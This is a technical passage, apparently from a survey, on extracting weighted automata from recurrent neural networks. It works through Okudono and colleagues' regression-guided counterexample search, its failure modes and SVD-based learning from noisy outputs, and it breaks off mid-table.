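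These results come from artificial languages and small networks, with 50 to 500 numbers per hidden layer. The clearest comparison with random sampling involves only two networks. In *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*, Weiss (2021) concluded that the partition is faster than random sampling but more complicated, and that it needs access to the hidden state, while random sampling works on a black box.

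### Merging states without a search for counterexamples

In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle use hidden states without equivalence queries. They record the network's inputs, hidden states and verdicts on a set of words and arrange them in a tree, where words with the same beginning share a path. They then merge states of the tree if their verdicts agree and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction. This reverses the approach of Weiss and colleagues, who start with one cell and split it. The result is a lattice automaton, whose transitions carry ranges of numbers instead of single letters, so it can also read sequences of real numbers.

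On the Tomita grammars, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on every test word and had between one and four states. These are the sizes of the smallest DFAs, not counting the rejecting state that the automaton can never leave. Slimi and colleagues conclude that their method is on a par with an earlier state-merging method by Merrill and Tsilivis. Slimi and colleagues' method did equally well on a version of the grammars in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. The figures replace those in an earlier workshop version, in which the researchers found programming errors.

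A perfect score on the Tomita grammars is weak evidence, since random sampling solves them too. The merged automaton accepts every recorded word that the network accepts, but it may also accept words that the network rejects. Without a search for counterexamples, these errors are found only if the test set happens to include such words.

### Why cells do not suffice for weighted automata

The splitting can end for a DFA because it has finitely many states, but a WFA can have infinitely many configurations. Suppose a network computes exactly 2ʲ − 1 on the word aʲ, and the hypothesis is the correct two-state WFA. If there are k cells, two of the first k + 1 words ε, a, aa and so on must share a cell. The hypothesis gives these two words different outputs, and the network's outputs match, so the algorithm has to split the cell. The same argument then applies to k + 1 cells, so the algorithm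 would keep splitting forever, although the hypothesis is already correct.

An error tolerance solves this problem for some functions. From j = 4 onwards, all values of 0.2 · 0.4ʲ lie between 0 and 0.0052, so with a tolerance of 0.01, five cells are enough: one for each of the first four words and one for all the rest. But for 2ʲ − 1, the difference between the outputs of two words doubles with every letter appended to both, so it eventually exceeds any tolerance.

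Even if the weights stay within fixed bounds, the number of cells can become unmanageable. Dividing the range of each of ten weights into ten intervals makes 10¹⁰ cells. A partition also loses information, because it treats neighbouring cells as unrelated states even though a WFA's output is linear in its configuration. A configuration halfway between two others gives an output halfway between theirs, whatever word follows. One way to avoid these problems is to extract only deterministic weighted automata, which are in one state at a time. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) does this using only a language model's outputs.

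Wickramasinghe and colleagues nevertheless propose using partitions for general WFAs, in a design that is still untested. Their algorithm computes a WFA from a block of the Hankel matrix and compares it with a cell automaton on test words. If the two give a word different values, the algorithm checks both against the network's output. If the WFA is wrong, the word is a counterexample, and the algorithm adds its prefixes and suffixes to the block. If only the cell automaton is wrong, the algorithm refines the cells, for example by k-means or with hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries. *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, by Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, describes a related method for DFAs that uses hyperplanes instead of SVMs, because training SVMs can take a lot of computation.

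The design seems to have two weaknesses. If each cell has a single output value, the endless splitting for 2ʲ − 1 will occur here too, unless a time limit stops it. The algorithm also returns a counterexample only where the WFA and the cell automaton disagree, so it misses every word for which both give the same wrong output. The method of Weiss and colleagues is stricter because it compares the network's output with the hypothesis at every hidden state it visits.

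Okudono and colleagues use an abstraction function p that predicts the automaton's configuration, a vector of real numbers, from the hidden state, without dividing the hidden states into cells.

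## Predicting the automaton's weights from the network's hidden state

Okudono and colleagues want the abstraction function p to satisfy

p(δ_R(w)) ≈ δ_A(w)

for as many words w as possible. The data come from the search for a counterexample. For each word that it examines, the search runs the network, records the hidden state δ_R(w) and computes the configuration δ_A(w) from the WFA's matrices. The hidden states are the inputs of the regression and the configurations are its targets. The method therefore needs access to the network's hidden state, though not to its weights.

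### A guide for the search, not an automaton

L* builds the WFA from the observation table, so the function p is not part of the extracted automaton. Only comparing the outputs f_R(w) and f_A(w) can show that the WFA is wrong. Okudono and colleagues use the hidden states "to prioritize counterexample candidates". The predictions determine which words the search tries first and which it stops extending.

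Even a perfect p would not show that the WFA is right, because when the hidden states are all different, some function fits any list of targets. Suppose a network outputs 2ʲ − 1 on the word aʲ and reaches a different hidden state for every j. Then one function maps these hidden states exactly to the configurations of the correct WFA, and another maps them exactly to those of the tripling automaton, which is wrong from aaa onwards.

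The search can compute δ_A(w) directly, but predicting it from the network's hidden state can help distinguish words that have the same WFA configuration. If the search compared only configurations, it would count a word as explored whenever it had already seen the word's configuration, even if the word's hidden state were unlike any seen before. Refitting p reduces the advantage of predicting. Two words with the same configuration have the same target, so a well-fitted p gives them nearly the same prediction, however differently the network processes them.

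### Two regression methods with the same formula

Any regression method could supply p. Okudono and colleagues tried kernel ridge regression and Gaussian process regression. Both use a kernel, a function k(h, h′) that measures how similar two hidden states are. A common choice is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 1 when the states are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Let h₁, …, hₙ be the hidden states of n examined words, and let y be the column of their targets for one state of the WFA. K is the n × n matrix with the entries k(hᵢ, hⱼ), and k(h) is the column of similarities between a new hidden state h and the n old ones. Kernel ridge regression looks for the function f that minimises

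(1/n) Σ (f(hᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ is a norm that increases as f becomes less smooth, and λ > 0 determines how heavily this counts. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, derive the solution:

f(h) = k(h)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y.

Gaussian process regression treats the unknown function as random. Before any data arrive, its values have a joint normal distribution, here with mean 0 and with covariances equal to the kernel's values. Each target also contains independent normal noise with variance σ². Given the targets, the value at h is again normally distributed, with mean and variance

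m(h) = k(h)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y  and  v(h) = k(h, h) − k(h)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(h).

The mean is the prediction. It equals the kernel ridge prediction if both methods use the same kernel and λ = σ²/n. Applying the formula to each WFA state's column of targets gives the whole predicted configuration.

Okudono and colleagues chose Gaussian process regression because it worked better in their trials. With matching settings, both methods would have made the same predictions and guided the search identically. The advantage must therefore come from differences in the kernel and its parameters, the amount of smoothing or the prior mean.

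The two methods differ in how users normally choose these settings. scikit-learn's *Comparison of kernel ridge and Gaussian process regression* explains that Gaussian process regression can adjust the kernel during fitting, by increasing the probability that the model assigns to the observed targets. Kernel ridge regression needs a separate search that compares the errors of many settings on held-out data. In a demonstration by scikit-learn, the Python library whose Gaussian process regression Okudono and colleagues used, both methods had to recover a sine wave from 40 noisy points. Kernel ridge regression failed with its default settings. After a 4.4-second search over 500 settings, its predictions were close to those of Gaussian process regression, which took 0.04 seconds to fit and tune. Tuning within each fit is a practical advantage because the counterexample search refits p repeatedly.

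The settings matter more when hidden states are long vectors. If two hidden states of 50 numbers differ by 0.5 in every coordinate, the kernel above gives them a similarity of only 0.002. Data from one then barely helps the regression make predictions for the other, unless tuning increases the distance over which hidden states count as similar.

### The cost of refitting

Fitting p to n examined words requires solving a linear system with an n × n matrix. Gaussian elimination does this in on the order of n³ operations, or about 8 billion for 2,000 words. If the search refitted p after every word, the total would grow like n⁴/4, which for 2,000 words is about 500 times as many operations as the last fit alone.

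Kiefer checks vectors for linear independence by keeping the earlier ones in a partly solved form, so each new vector takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³. The same idea reduces the work for K as long as the kernel and the noise level stay fixed, because a new word only adds one row and one column. But tuning the kernel also changes the existing entries of K, so each tuning step needs a new solution, which takes on the order of n³ operations.

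After each refit, the search must also recompute its predictions for all the examined words. If the search has stored the hidden states, it doesn't need to run the network again. Each new WFA that L* proposes adds more computation, because the configurations change and the next equivalence query starts with a new p and no examined words.

### When two configurations count as near

To decide whether a prediction is good enough, and whether two words have led to similar places, Okudono and colleagues define a nearness relation. For a WFA with |Q| states and final vector β, two configurations x and y are near if

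Σ βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² < e²/|Q|,

where e is the error tolerance. Near configurations always give outputs less than e apart. The difference between the outputs is (x − y) · β, a sum of the |Q| terms βᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of |Q| numbers is at most |Q| times the sum of their squares. So

((x − y) · β)² ≤ |Q| Σ βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² < |Q| · e²/|Q| = e².

This relation is not transitive, although Okudono and colleagues call it an equivalence relation. For example, in a one-state WFA with final weight 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the weight 0.04 is near both 0 and 0.08, but 0 and 0.08 are not near each other.

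A more serious limitation is that the inequality covers only the current output, not the outputs after further symbols. A state with final weight 0 drops out of the sum, even if the weight on that state determines the output after the next symbol. The correct WFA for 2ʲ − 1 has the final vector (0, 1), so the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 0) are near at every tolerance. Both give the output 0 now, but after ten more symbols the outputs are 1,023 and 0.

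This also happens in a WFA that Okudono and colleagues extracted from a network trained on words of digits and parentheses. A balanced word had the value 1 − (1/2)ᴺ, where N is its greatest nesting depth, and an unbalanced word had the value 0. The WFA has three states and a final vector of about (−0.53, 0, 0.85). According to its published matrices, its configuration is about (0, 0.50, 0) after an opening parenthesis and (0, 0, 0) after an unmatched closing one. The two configurations are near at every tolerance. But adding a closing parenthesis to the first word balances it, and the WFA returns 0.50, while no continuation can balance the second word, and the output stays at 0. Even a p that predicted both configurations perfectly would not help the search distinguish them.

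For present outputs, however, the relation can be stricter than necessary. After ε, the same WFA has a configuration of about (−0.42, 0, −0.26), and its output is 0 because two terms, 0.22 and −0.22, cancel. This configuration gives the same output as (0, 0, 0) but is not near it, because the squared terms cannot cancel and their sum of about 0.10 is far above the limit of 0.0008 for e = 0.05.

A relation that also compared outputs after further symbols would avoid the first problem. In slides from 2019, Okudono and colleagues suggested adding bisimulation, which compares states by their future behaviour as well as their present output.

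### When the search refits p

The obvious rule would be to refit p whenever its prediction for the word under examination is not near that word's configuration. Okudono and colleagues decided against this to save time and to keep isolated outliers from influencing p. Instead, they adapted a test from Weiss and colleagues. When the search examines a word w, it refits p if there is an earlier word u for which

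- p(δ_R(u)) is not near δ_A(u), and
- p(δ_R(u)) is near p(δ_R(w)).

The refit uses all the examined words, including w. A wrong prediction for w can trigger a refit only after the search examines another word with a similar prediction.

The following example uses a one-state WFA over the letters a, b and c. Its weight starts at 1, and its final weight is also 1, so configuration and output are the same number. The letter a multiplies the weight by 0.5, b by 0 and c by 0.9. The network's hidden state is also a single number. Suppose that the search has fitted p to the words ε and a, with hidden states 0 and 1 and targets 1 and 0.5. With the kernel exp(−(h − h′)²/2), a prior mean of zero and no noise, the formula becomes

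p(h) = 1.102 · exp(−h²/2) − 0.169 · exp(−(h − 1)²/2).

Halfway between the two known hidden states, at 0.5, the prediction is a plausible 0.82. It is much worse for the words c and cc, whose hidden states are 3 and 4:

| Word | Hidden state | Configuration | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 3 | 0.9 | −0.011 |
| cc | 4 | 0.81 | −0.002 |

When the search examines c, it does not refit p, because the predictions for ε and a are right. If it then examines cc, the prediction is close to the one for c, which was wrong by more than 0.9, so the search refits p to all four words. It is unclear whether this is the best time to refit, and the 2019 slides list different timing as an open question.

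### Unfamiliar hidden states look explored

The refit in this example depends on the search reaching cc. The search may never reach it, because it stops extending a word once more than M examined words have predictions close to that word's prediction. Okudono and colleagues do not report the failure described here, which follows from the formulas and the published algorithm.

When a hidden state h is far from every fitted hidden state, all entries of k(h) are close to 0, and so is the prediction. This can make an unfamiliar word look like one the search has already encountered, because in a minimal WFA the configuration is the zero vector after any word whose continuations all have output 0. Such words can be very common. In the parentheses language, an unmatched closing parenthesis is enough to make the output 0 for every continuation.

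In the one-state example, every word that begins with b has configuration 0. Suppose the search has examined six of these words, and their hidden states are different numbers between −6 and −5. The predictions for them are almost exactly 0, which is correct. Then the search examines c, with M = 5 and e = 0.05. The prediction for c is −0.011, which is near all six others, so c looks explored. There is no refit either, because none of the earlier predictions was wrong.

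The search still compares the network's output on c with the WFA's, but it doesn't add ca, cb or cc to its candidates. Since it reaches longer words only by extending shorter ones, it will try no other word beginning with c during this equivalence query. If the network returned 0.1 on ca and the WFA returned 0.45, the search would miss this counterexample. A later refit could correct the prediction for c, but the algorithm does not return to words it has stopped extending.

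A different prior mean would change the problem but not remove it. According to *Compare GPs and kernel ridge regression (KRR)*, scikit-learn's Gaussian process regression can centre the targets automatically, while its kernel ridge regression cannot. With centred targets, the predictions for distant hidden states in the example would be near 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. These predictions would no longer resemble those for words that begin with b, but they would still resemble one another.

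The variance v(h) shows when a prediction is unreliable. Its square root, the standard deviation of the prediction, is 0.17 at the hidden state 0.5 and 0.99 at 3, almost as high as the value of 1 before any data. The published algorithm uses only the mean, but it could treat a word as explored only if the standard deviation is also small. This would not require Gaussian process regression, because Kanagawa and colleagues show that the variance also measures the worst-case error of kernel ridge regression. Okudono and colleagues mention the related idea of finding counterexamples with acquisition functions, which use a Gaussian process's predictions to choose the next point to test, as future work.

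### When no p can fit

Sometimes the problem is in the WFA rather than the regression. Suppose two words u and w lead the network to the same hidden state but the WFA to different configurations. Then no function p can predict both configurations from that hidden state. The argument that follows is also based on the definitions, not on a published finding about the algorithm.

From the same hidden state, the network gives the same output on uv and wv for every continuation v. For the WFA, the difference between the two outputs is

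f_A(uv) − f_A(wv) = (δ_A(u) − δ_A(w)) · A_v β.

If the WFA gave the same output on uv and wv for every continuation v, the difference between its configurations after u and w would be orthogonal to all the vectors A_v β. In a minimal WFA with n states, these vectors span all n dimensions, as *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (2013) explains, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. Since the two configurations are different, the WFA must give different outputs on uv and wv for some v. The network gives the same output on both, so the WFA must be wrong on at least one of them.

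The hypothesis WFAs that L* builds are minimal, so the argument applies to them. By Kiefer's bound, some such v has at most n − 1 letters, and his algorithm can find it from the WFA's matrices without running the network. If the WFA's outputs on the two words differ by D, the WFA is wrong by at least D/2 on one of them. That word is a counterexample if D is at least 2e.

Suppose that the letter a has the same effect as in the WFA for 2ʲ − 1, and that u and w share a hidden state but have the configurations (1, 0) and (0.8, 0). The WFA outputs 0 on both. After one more a, it outputs 1 on ua and 0.8 on wa, while the network gives both the same output. The WFA therefore differs from the network by at least 0.1 on one of them, which is twice the tolerance of 0.05.

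The published algorithm does not draw this conclusion. Its regression has the same input twice, with different targets. Without noise, K has two equal rows and so has no inverse. With a little noise, and no other hidden states close by, p returns approximately the average, (0.9, 0). Because the first state has final weight 0, this prediction is near both configurations, and the search finds nothing to correct. If the configurations differed in a weight that the nearness relation counts, the search could refit p, but would get the same average. Every later word with a similar prediction could trigger another useless refit.

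Exactly equal hidden states will be rare in a trained network. If two states are only very close, the network's outputs usually stay close on short continuations but may diverge on long ones. The argument then no longer proves that the WFA is wrong, but uv and wv are still promising candidates for counterexamples, and checking them takes two runs of the network. Weiss and colleagues run this kind of check before they split a cell. Okudono and colleagues kept the test that detects a bad fit, but their algorithm always responds to a bad fit by changing p.

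## Searching for a word on which network and automaton disagree

Algorithm 1 of Okudono and colleagues answers one equivalence query. It takes the network, the current WFA, the error tolerance e and the concentration threshold M, and returns either a counterexample or "equivalent". It compares outputs to confirm a counterexample and uses the hidden state for all other decisions.

### The algorithm step by step

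1. Choose an initial p that is correct for the empty word, so that p(δ_R(ε)) = δ_A(ε). Put ε in a queue of candidates. The set of examined words is still empty.
2. Take the word w with the highest priority out of the queue. If the queue is empty, answer "equivalent".
3. Run the network on w and compute the WFA's output. If the two differ by at least e, return w as a counterexample.
4. Test whether p is consistent. The test fails if some earlier word has a wrong prediction that is near the prediction for w.
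5. If the test fails, refit p to all the examined words and w.
6. Add w to the examined words. Count the examined words whose predictions are near the prediction for w, including w itself.
7. If the count is at most M, add wσ to the queue for every symbol σ. Otherwise add nothing. Return to step 2.

The answer "equivalent" means that the queue ran out before the search found a word on which the outputs of the network and the automaton differed by e or more. Every unexamined word begins with an examined word that the search did not extend.

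The search can skip the extensions of w because a WFA's next configuration depends only on its current one and the next symbol. If several examined words have led to nearly the same configuration as w, their extensions should lead to nearly the same configurations as the extensions of w. On their conference poster, Okudono and colleagues describe this as pruning where "the search is enough". The argument is only approximate, because nearness guarantees similar outputs only at present, not after further symbols.

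The exploration by Weiss and colleagues follows only the first word that reaches each cell, which corresponds to M = 1. With a larger M, the search follows several words from the same neighbourhood, in case the network treats them differently later.

### Which word comes next

The priority of a candidate wσ is the distance from the predicted configuration of w to the nearest configuration of any other examined word. A large distance means that no other examined word has a similar configuration, so there is little evidence about how the network and automaton compare there.

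Suppose a one-state WFA starts with weight 1, the letter a multiplies the weight by 0.5, c multiplies it by 0.9, and p predicts every weight correctly. The search examines ε, then a, then c. The prediction for a is 0.5, which is 0.5 away from its nearest neighbour, the prediction of 1 for ε, so aa and ac get priority 0.5. The prediction for c is 0.9, which is only 0.1 away from the one for ε, so ca and cc get priority 0.1 and the search tries them after aa and ac.

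All extensions of a word have the same priority, because the search has not yet run the network on them to get their hidden states. With a 15-symbol alphabet, 15 candidates tie each time. The algorithm also computes each candidate's priority only when adding it to the queue, so the order of older candidates still depends on predictions from before the latest refit.

The priority measures how unfamiliar a region is and doesn't account for how far apart the network's and automaton's outputs are. If their outputs on a word differ by just less than e, this strongly suggests that one of the word's extensions may be a counterexample, but the search gives the word no preference.

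### A network that stops halving

Suppose a network reads words made of one letter, a, and its hidden state is a single number h. It starts at h = 1, and each letter changes h to max(0.5h, 0.2). The output is h itself, so the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and so on. L* begins with the outputs on ε and a, which are 1 and 0.5, and proposes the one-state WFA that gives the word of n letters the value 0.5ⁿ. This WFA matches the network on words of up to two letters. On longer words, its value keeps halving while the network's output stays at 0.2, so the gap between them approaches 0.2.

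Let the tolerance be e = 0.1. The WFA's only final weight is 1, so two predictions are near if they differ by less than 0.1. The initial p predicts 1 for every hidden state, and each refit uses a straight line.

| Word | Network | WFA | Gap | Refit p? | Prediction | Examined words nearby | M = 1 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 1 | add a | add a |
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no | 1 | 2 | answer "equivalent" | add aa |
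| aa | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | yes | 0.25 | 1 | | add aaa |
| aaa | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.075 | no | 0.2 | 2 | | add aaaa |
| aaaa | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.1375 | | | | | return aaaa |

When the search examines a, p predicts 1 although the configuration is 0.5. The consistency test does not detect this error because it checks only earlier words, and the prediction for ε is correct. p now predicts 1 for both examined words. With M = 1, two nearby words are too many, so the search does not extend a. The queue is then empty, and the search returns "equivalent".

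With M = 2, the search continues to aa. The prediction is again 1, as it was for a, where it was wrong by 0.5. The test fails, and the search fits a line through (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), which gives p(h) = h. The prediction for aa becomes 0.25, and no other examined word is near it.

The gap between the network and the automaton at aaa is 0.075, within the tolerance. The prediction for aaa is 0.2, and aa is nearby with a prediction of 0.25. The count is exactly 2, so the search adds aaaa and then finds the counterexample.

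The search with M = 1 would have failed even if it had started with p(h) = h instead of the poor initial p. It would have gone on to aaa, counted two nearby words there and stopped one letter too soon.

The result here depends on M. With M = 1, the extracted automaton is the one-state WFA, which is wrong on every word of three or more letters. With M = 2, L* adds the suffixes of aaaa as columns. The rows of ε, a, aa and aaa are then linearly independent, and the row of aaaa equals the row of aaa, so the resulting WFA has four states. It matches the network on words of every length. The next equivalence query correctly ends with "equivalent" after at most five letters, because all words from aaa onwards share the hidden state 0.2 and therefore the same prediction.

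The counterexample also had a low priority. The prediction for aaa is 0.05 from the prediction for aa, so aaaa entered the queue with priority 0.05, compared with 0.25 for aaa. This makes no difference with a one-letter alphabet, because the queue never holds more than one word. With a larger alphabet, many candidates from less familiar regions might have come before aaaa.

### How much searching M buys

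No single value of M is large enough for every case. In the example, a tolerance closer to 0.2 means that the gap needs more letters to reach it. Meanwhile the search keeps counting words with nearly the same prediction:

| Tolerance e | Letters in the shortest counterexample | Gap on that word | Smallest M that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.138 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 0.169 | 3 |
| 0.19 | 7 | 0.192 | 5 |
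| 0.199 | 10 | 0.199 | 8 |

The hidden state stops changing after three letters, but the WFA's configuration keeps changing. A search that relies on predictions from the hidden state treats all words past that point as equivalent, and it needs a larger M to continue through them until it finds the difference.

The price of a larger M is more words to examine. If p no longer changes, the number of words has an upper limit, which follows from the definition of nearness. For each state i of the WFA, multiply the predicted weight xᵢ by the final weight βᵢ, and divide the range of the products into intervals of length e/|Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. This divides the predictions into boxes, and two predictions in the same box are always near. The search can extend at most M words in each box, because the next word there has more than M nearby words, including itself. With N boxes, it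 therefore examines at most

1 + |Σ| · M · N

words. For a one-state WFA with predictions between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, about ten boxes are enough. With M = 5 and 15 symbols, the limit is about 750 words, or 23 seconds at 30 milliseconds a run. For ten states and a tolerance of 0.05, each of the ten products needs 200 intervals if it ranges over a length of 1. That makes 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, boxes, so the limit is of no practical use. The search will usually visit only a small part of this space, but nothing in the algorithm ensures that it does.

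The limit grows in proportion to M, but the computation needed for each fit grows with the cube of the number of examined words. Large alphabets also require more computation, because every extended word adds one candidate per symbol. Okudono and colleagues give 15 symbols as the current maximum and leave larger alphabets, which natural language would require, to future work.

They also leave open how to choose M for a given problem. From the network trained on parentheses, Okudono and colleagues extracted the three-state WFA when M was 5 and a six-state WFA when M was 15.

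### Why the search may never end

The limit on the number of words holds only if p stops changing and the predictions stay within a bounded region. Neither is certain, and Okudono and colleagues say they cannot guarantee termination.

The search can run forever even when the WFA is correct and p is accurate. For example, a network whose hidden state starts at 1 and doubles with every letter, and whose output is the hidden state minus 1, computes 2ʲ − 1 on the word aʲ. The hypothesis is the correct two-state WFA from the earlier example, whose configuration after j letters is (2 − 2ʲ, 2ʲ − 1). With M = 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, the search refits p at aa, and a straight line for each weight then predicts every configuration exactly. From there on, the predicted outputs are 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. No two words are ever near each other, so the count is always 1 and the search never ends, although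 no counterexample exists.

With the kernel described earlier, a fixed p gives bounded predictions however large the hidden states become, so the search can run forever only if it keeps refitting p. Each refit can move the predictions for words already examined further apart, so that a neighbourhood that looked full no longer does and the search resumes extending words there.

Searching by priority can also leave some candidates in the queue forever, whereas a breadth-first search, which tries shorter words first, eventually reaches them all. Suppose that the doubling network has a second letter, b, and that the search breaks ties in favour of a. Each further a leads to a prediction about twice as far from its nearest neighbour as the one before. The extensions of the longest word therefore always have the highest priority, and the search never reaches ab. If ab were a counterexample, the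 search would miss it, though it would never return a verdict that the automaton is equivalent.

In experiments in June 2019, Okudono and colleagues stopped each extraction after 10,000 seconds. A search stopped by a time limit has neither found a counterexample nor met the condition for returning "equivalent".

### A limit on length

With a length cut-off L, the search does not extend words of L letters, so it ends however p behaves. The cut-off cannot replace M, because trying every word of up to 10 letters over 15 symbols would still take almost 600 years. It ends branches on which the predictions never become crowded.

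One reason to limit the length of the words searched is that the network may not have been trained on longer ones. If it has seen only words of up to 20 symbols, a disagreement on a word of 60 symbols may reveal little about what it learned. Its behaviour on longer words still matters, however, if it will receive them in practice.

The theory of WFAs gives another reason. If the network behaved exactly like a ten-state WFA and the hypothesis also had ten states, then by Kiefer's bound any difference between them would show up on some word of at most 19 letters. A trained network only resembles a WFA, so the bound can guide the choice of L but doesn't prove that the two agree on longer words. In the halving example, the search would return "equivalent" for every M if L were 3, because the shortest counterexample has four letters.

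### The first version of the algorithm

The first version of the paper, also from 2019, describes a different search that addresses some weaknesses of the later one but has others of its own.

The search was breadth-first, and its tolerance grew with the length of the word. A word w of length |w| counted as a counterexample only if the outputs differed by at least e · (|w| + 1). With e = 0.005, a word of 20 letters needed a difference of 0.105. In the halving example with e = 0.1, the search would never find a counterexample, because the tolerance is at least 0.2 for any nonempty word and the outputs always differ by less than 0.2.

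The consistency test was stricter. It failed if some earlier word u had a prediction close to that for w but the WFA's configurations after u and w were far apart. An error in the prediction for w itself could therefore cause an immediate refit. In the halving example, ε and a share the prediction 1 but have the configurations 1 and 0.5, so this test would have failed at a, not only at aa.

Before refitting p, the first version checked whether the WFA was wrong, much as Weiss and colleagues do before they split a cell. It looked for a suffix s for which the WFA's outputs on the words us and ws clearly differed. It then compared the network and the WFA on ws and on all earlier words with similar predictions, each extended by s. The search could therefore find a counterexample several letters beyond the words it had examined.

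Finally, if p had changed by the time the queue was empty, the first version restarted the search from the empty word with the new p. This let it return to words it had stopped extending because of a wrong prediction. The later version keeps no record of such words to retry. Restarting takes time, however, and if p needed refitting in every pass, the search would repeat forever unless it found a counterexample.

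### Extensions that the authors proposed

Okudono and colleagues suggest acquisition functions, adversarial attacks and reinforcement learning as other ways to find counterexamples. *Causality-Aided Falsification*, a 2017 paper on finding inputs that make a system fail, describes an acquisition function as a balance between exploration and exploitation. Exploration favours inputs whose prediction is uncertain, and exploitation favours inputs whose predicted value is close to failure. The published priority uses only exploration. An acquisition function could also favour trying aaaa next because of the gap of 0.075 on aaa.

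Adapting this idea to automaton extraction would require giving the regression the WFA's configuration as well as the hidden state. The hidden state alone is not enough to predict the gap, since aaa and aaaa have the same hidden state, 0.2, but gaps of 0.075 and 0.1375. The search would also have to rate each candidate using the shorter word that it extends, as the present priority does. Computing the candidate's own hidden state would mean running the network on it, which already shows whether it is a counterexample.

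Adversarial attacks change an input step by step until the network's output changes in a chosen way. Many of them follow gradients, which requires the network's weights. A search that used such an attack would need more access than the current method, for which reading the hidden state is enough.

Another proposal is to compare the network and automaton only on words from a fixed language. If this language describes the inputs the network was meant to handle, the search could use a large M without spending time on meaningless words. For a network that reads arithmetic expressions, the search could skip strings that no one would enter. A length cut-off is a simple case of the same idea. The algorithm would have to be changed to extend words outside the language without comparing the outputs on them, because such a word can be the beginning of a word inside the language.

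Okudono and colleagues released their implementation, but no published follow-up appears to have built any of these extensions for weighted automata. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes the method most similar to the fixed language, for networks that accept or reject words. It starts from a specification automaton that describes the words the network is allowed to accept. L* learns a hypothesis from the network, and a model checker looks for a word that the hypothesis accepts and the specification forbids. If the network also accepts this word, it has made a mistake. The specification directs the search towards relevant words, but the aim is to find errors in the network, not to restrict the words on which an automaton must match it.

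Guided search for counterexamples continued in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021), which extracts grammars for nested structures such as brackets and tests them with a mixture of random sampling and A* search. A* is a best-first method that ranks each candidate by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) point out that this search runs over the internal state of a recurrent network, so it can't be used on transformers or on any model whose only available output is whether it accepts a word. They use random sampling alone, which loses the guidance of the hidden state but provides a PAC guarantee and works on any model that accepts or rejects words.

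## Building the automaton from noisy network outputs

The hidden states guide only the search for counterexamples. L* builds each new WFA from the network's outputs alone. Exact linear algebra works poorly for this step because it copies every small irregularity in the outputs into the automaton.

### One wrong output

Suppose a network has learned to halve its output with every letter a, so that it should return 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 on ε, a, aa and aaa. It follows this rule on every word except aa, where it returns 0.26. The error of 0.01 is usually called noise, but the network returns 0.26 every time, so averaging the replies to repeated membership queries would not help.

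With ε and a as rows and columns, the correct outputs give the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25). The second is half the first, so the rank is one and one state is enough. If the output on aa is 0.26 instead, the determinant is 0.26 − 0.25 = 0.01. A 2 × 2 matrix has rank below two only if its determinant is 0, so any output on aa other than 0.25 requires a second state. Larger blocks have the same problem, and Balle and Mohri point out that random errors give the block full rank, however low the rank of the correct block is.

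Exact learning then adds access words until the table has as many rows as columns, and each counterexample adds more columns. If the target is a WFA with n states, this process stops at rank n, but for a network the rank can be much higher or have no limit. The smallest exact WFA for the network above has four states, one for the halving and three to recognise words of exactly two letters. If the only error were on the word of 20 letters, reproducing it would take 21 extra states. If a network deviates slightly on every word, its Hankel matrix may have infinite rank, and exact learning would never finish.

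### Cutting off small singular values

The remedy that Okudono and colleagues take from Balle and Mohri is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes the block H as

H = U D Vᵀ,

where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and D is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values, in decreasing order. A singular value measures how much one pair of columns contributes to H. The algorithm keeps the singular values that are at least as large as the rank tolerance τ, together with their columns in U and V, and discards the rest. If k values remain, the product is the closest matrix to H of rank k, and the WFA has k states:

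- α = Vᵀ h_S, where h_S is the row of ε;
- β = D⁻¹ Uᵀ h_P, where h_P is the column of ε;
- A_σ = D⁻¹ Uᵀ H_σ V, where H_σ is the block for the same access words with σ appended.

These are least-squares solutions, because noisy equations rarely have an exact solution. The formulas for α and β follow Wickramasinghe and colleagues. Balle and Mohri's survey swaps h_S and h_P, which makes the dimensions inconsistent unless the block is square. Each state now corresponds to a singular vector instead of an access word, so α is no longer a 1 followed by zeros.

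The computation takes on the order of |Σ| · k operations for each entry of H, or about 40,000 in total for a 20 × 20 block with ten symbols and ten states. Filling the table with network outputs takes far longer.

In the example, the correct block has singular values 1.25 and 0, and the noisy one has about 1.252 and 0.008. With τ = 0.01, only 1.252 remains. The formulas give a one-state WFA whose output on a word of j letters is about 0.998 · 0.506ʲ. This output is wrong on every word, but by no more than 0.006, and the error approaches zero as words get longer.

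### A closer fit to short words

With τ = 0.001, both singular values remain, and the WFA reproduces every output in the table, including the wrong one. Its outputs follow the recurrence

f(n+2) = −0.5 f(n+1) + 0.51 f(n).

| Letters | Network | One state (τ = 0.01) | Two states (τ = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
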